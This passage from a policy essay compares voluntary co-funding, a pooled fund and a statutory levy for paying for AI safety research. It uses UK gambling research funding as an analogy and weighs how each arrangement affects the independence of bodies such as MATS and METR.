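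Some academics wanted UKRI to bar anyone who had recently taken money from GambleAware. John McAlaney, a psychologist who studies online gambling, told Times Higher Education that this would exclude nearly every established researcher in the field. An independent AI safety fund that refused everyone with past lab funding, a lab mentor or free use of a lab's models would likewise have few experienced people left to support.

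McAlaney also hoped that respectable funding would attract good psychologists who had avoided gambling research for fear of harming their reputations. If he is right, independent funding can increase the number of researchers, but it is too early to tell. *Treatment of harmful gambling*, a review, found little British research on gambling treatment. It mentions the lack of a levy as one suggested reason and notes that countries with levies, such as Australia, may have produced more. But the review doesn't test this, and the government's assessment of the new system isn't due until about 2030.

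The levy also replaces the industry's influence with the government's. The culture secretary and the Treasury must consent to how the money is spent, according to the terms of reference for the *Gambling Levy Programme Board* (2025). A government that hoped to attract AI companies might be as reluctant as a lab to fund research that supported halting those companies' work.

### Comparing the three arrangements

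A levy and a pooled fund can be combined, as in the gambling system. In the table, "pooled fund" means a voluntary one, so that the effect of making payment compulsory is clear.

| | Voluntary co-funding | Pooled fund | Statutory levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | Whatever each lab offers, which may be almost nothing | The same, but steadier if labs pay years in advance | Predictable, and every lab above the threshold pays |
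| Added training | Real if charities keep giving and there are enough mentors | Similar, and the fund can favour subjects that labs neglect | Little if labs can reclaim the money, more if it goes to outside programmes |
| Independence | Weak, because a lab can drop a critic | Good against one lab, poor against all of them | Good against labs, but ministers gain influence |

Voluntary co-funding is good enough for a programme that mainly trains people for lab safety teams, since its aims are close to the labs' own. It suits MATS less well, because MATS also trains people who go on to METR and the AI Security Institute, where staff may have to tell a lab or a minister that a model is unsafe. A pooled fund would be a reasonable compromise for MATS and would need no new law.

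A levy might be the only way METR would accept the labs' money. METR already takes funding from the AI Security Institute and does paid work for the European AI Office, so it evidently doesn't object to public money. If a government collected a levy from every lab and an independent research council awarded the grants, no lab could cut METR's funding for publishing a damaging report.
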